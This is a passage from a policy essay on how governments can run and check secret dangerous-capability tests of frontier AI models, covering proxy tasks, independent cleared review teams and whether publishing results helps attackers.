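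The calibration would need many models. If ten models score below 50% on the public tasks and all ten fail the secret test, the data are still compatible with up to about 26% of such models passing it. The true uncertainty is larger, because models from the same company tend to have similar strengths and so aren't fully independent evidence.

A stand-in also becomes less reliable over time. If developers train on the public tasks, scores on them will rise even if performance on the secret ones doesn't, causing false alarms. Missing a real gain is more dangerous, and this can happen when an actor gives a model a restricted asset that sharply improves its performance on the secret tasks but not on the public ones. The agency therefore has to repeat the calibration with new models and, where it can, with the asset connected. Stand-ins are best suited to watching for gains that come from public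 tools, and a sudden rise in the public score is a good reason to run the secret test again.

### A second cleared team

A second team with clearance can check a secret test that outsiders can't. Suppose the first team's test catches 60% of dangerous models, and 120 of the 820 models it clears are dangerous, or about 15%. If the second team catches 60% of those 120, only 48 dangerous models remain among 748, or about 6%. But if it reuses the first team's tasks and software, it may catch only 10% of them, and about 13% of the remaining models would be dangerous. The second team should therefore build at least some of its own tasks and choose its own scaffold. Irregular's and AISI's different findings about GPT-6 Astra show how much a second set of targets can add.

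The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors for the White House's review. The paper objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch errors. The research centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

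The proposal solves the clearance problem and would protect the review from company pressure. It offers less protection from government pressure, since the centres work for the same agencies whose judgements they would check. A foreign team would be more independent of the government. The American and British institutes have tested models jointly before, but the dispute in September showed that one government can interrupt the other's access. Allies are also unlikely to share their most sensitive assets, so a foreign team might be able to check the test run without the asset but not the asset gain.

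### Can a summary help an attacker?

Campus Technology notes that detailed tests of hacking ability could give attackers a guide to evaluating or improving their own systems. A short summary can help them too. Suppose an attacker has six candidate models, only one of which can do the job, and needs a month to try each. Finding the right one would take three and a half months on average, but only one month with a summary that names it. An agency that announces that its archive raised a model's success rate from 20% to 60% also tells foreign spies that the archive is worth stealing.

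The NNSA has good reason to keep secret any finding that a certain model answers questions about nuclear weapons correctly. Most people couldn't tell whether such answers were right, so official confirmation would itself be valuable information. The usual objection is that attackers can find out for themselves what a public model can do. This is largely true for hacking, because an attacker can tell when a break-in has worked, but it is much less convincing for nuclear weapons.

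Another reply is that defenders also need the information, and the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy test is an example. An agency can give defenders most of this benefit at less risk by waiting to share the information until a developer has strengthened its safeguards or a software maker has repaired a flaw. Delay helps much less with open-weight models.

Secrecy can also hide errors and abuse. Deana El-Mallawany, lead counsel in Protect Democracy's lawsuit, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption and mistakes that openness could prevent. That is a strong argument for publishing a review's rules and information about the quality of its tests, but a weaker one for publishing every result, since only the results could show an attacker which model to use.

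If an agency announces only clean results, attackers will learn to read its silence about a model as a sign that the model is dangerous. The agency can prevent this by publishing the same kinds of facts about every test, such as its date, its budget and its estimated ability to catch dangerous models, and by giving the sensitive results only to the developer and to cleared reviewers.
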